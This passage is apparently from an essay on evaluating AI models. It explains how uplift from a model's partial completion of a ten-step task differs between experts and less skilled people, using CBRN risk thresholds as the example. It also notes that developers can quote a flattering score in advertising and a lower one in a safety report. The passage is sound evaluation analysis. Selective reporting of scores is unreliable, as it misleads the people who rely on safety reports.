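But the model doesn't always help the strongest finisher most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes risk thresholds that specify who receives the help. One threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat or to a medium-skilled person working on a known one. Uplift is the person's chance of success with the model minus their chance without it.

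If the model reliably completes the first five steps of the ten-step task, the expert's chance of finishing all ten rises from 0.60 to 0.77. A less skilled person might complete each of the first five steps half the time and each of the last five 90% of the time. With the same help, their chance of finishing rises from 0.02 to 0.59, more than three times the expert's gain. An evaluator who tested only with experts would miss this larger uplift, even though experts are still more likely to finish the task.

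### Several scores for one state

One objection to scoring a state for several finishers is that it is expensive, because each finisher needs its own set of attempts and experts' time costs a lot. Another is that developers can pick whichever score suits them. From step 6, a developer could accurately quote the 50% checklist score in an advertisement and the 2% chance in a safety report.

A developer that publishes a single score can still choose the finisher first. Readers of a report that gives only the 2% score can't see that an expert's help would have raised it to 41%. Developers could limit this choice by naming the finishers before they run the test.

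The cost is also lower than it first appears, because most decisions don't need every score. A supervisor deciding whether to leave the model running needs only the chance that the model will finish the task on its own. The chance that a person on duty could finish it matters only if that person might take over. Evaluators can reserve the expensive expert-assisted attempts for tasks where misuse would do serious harm.
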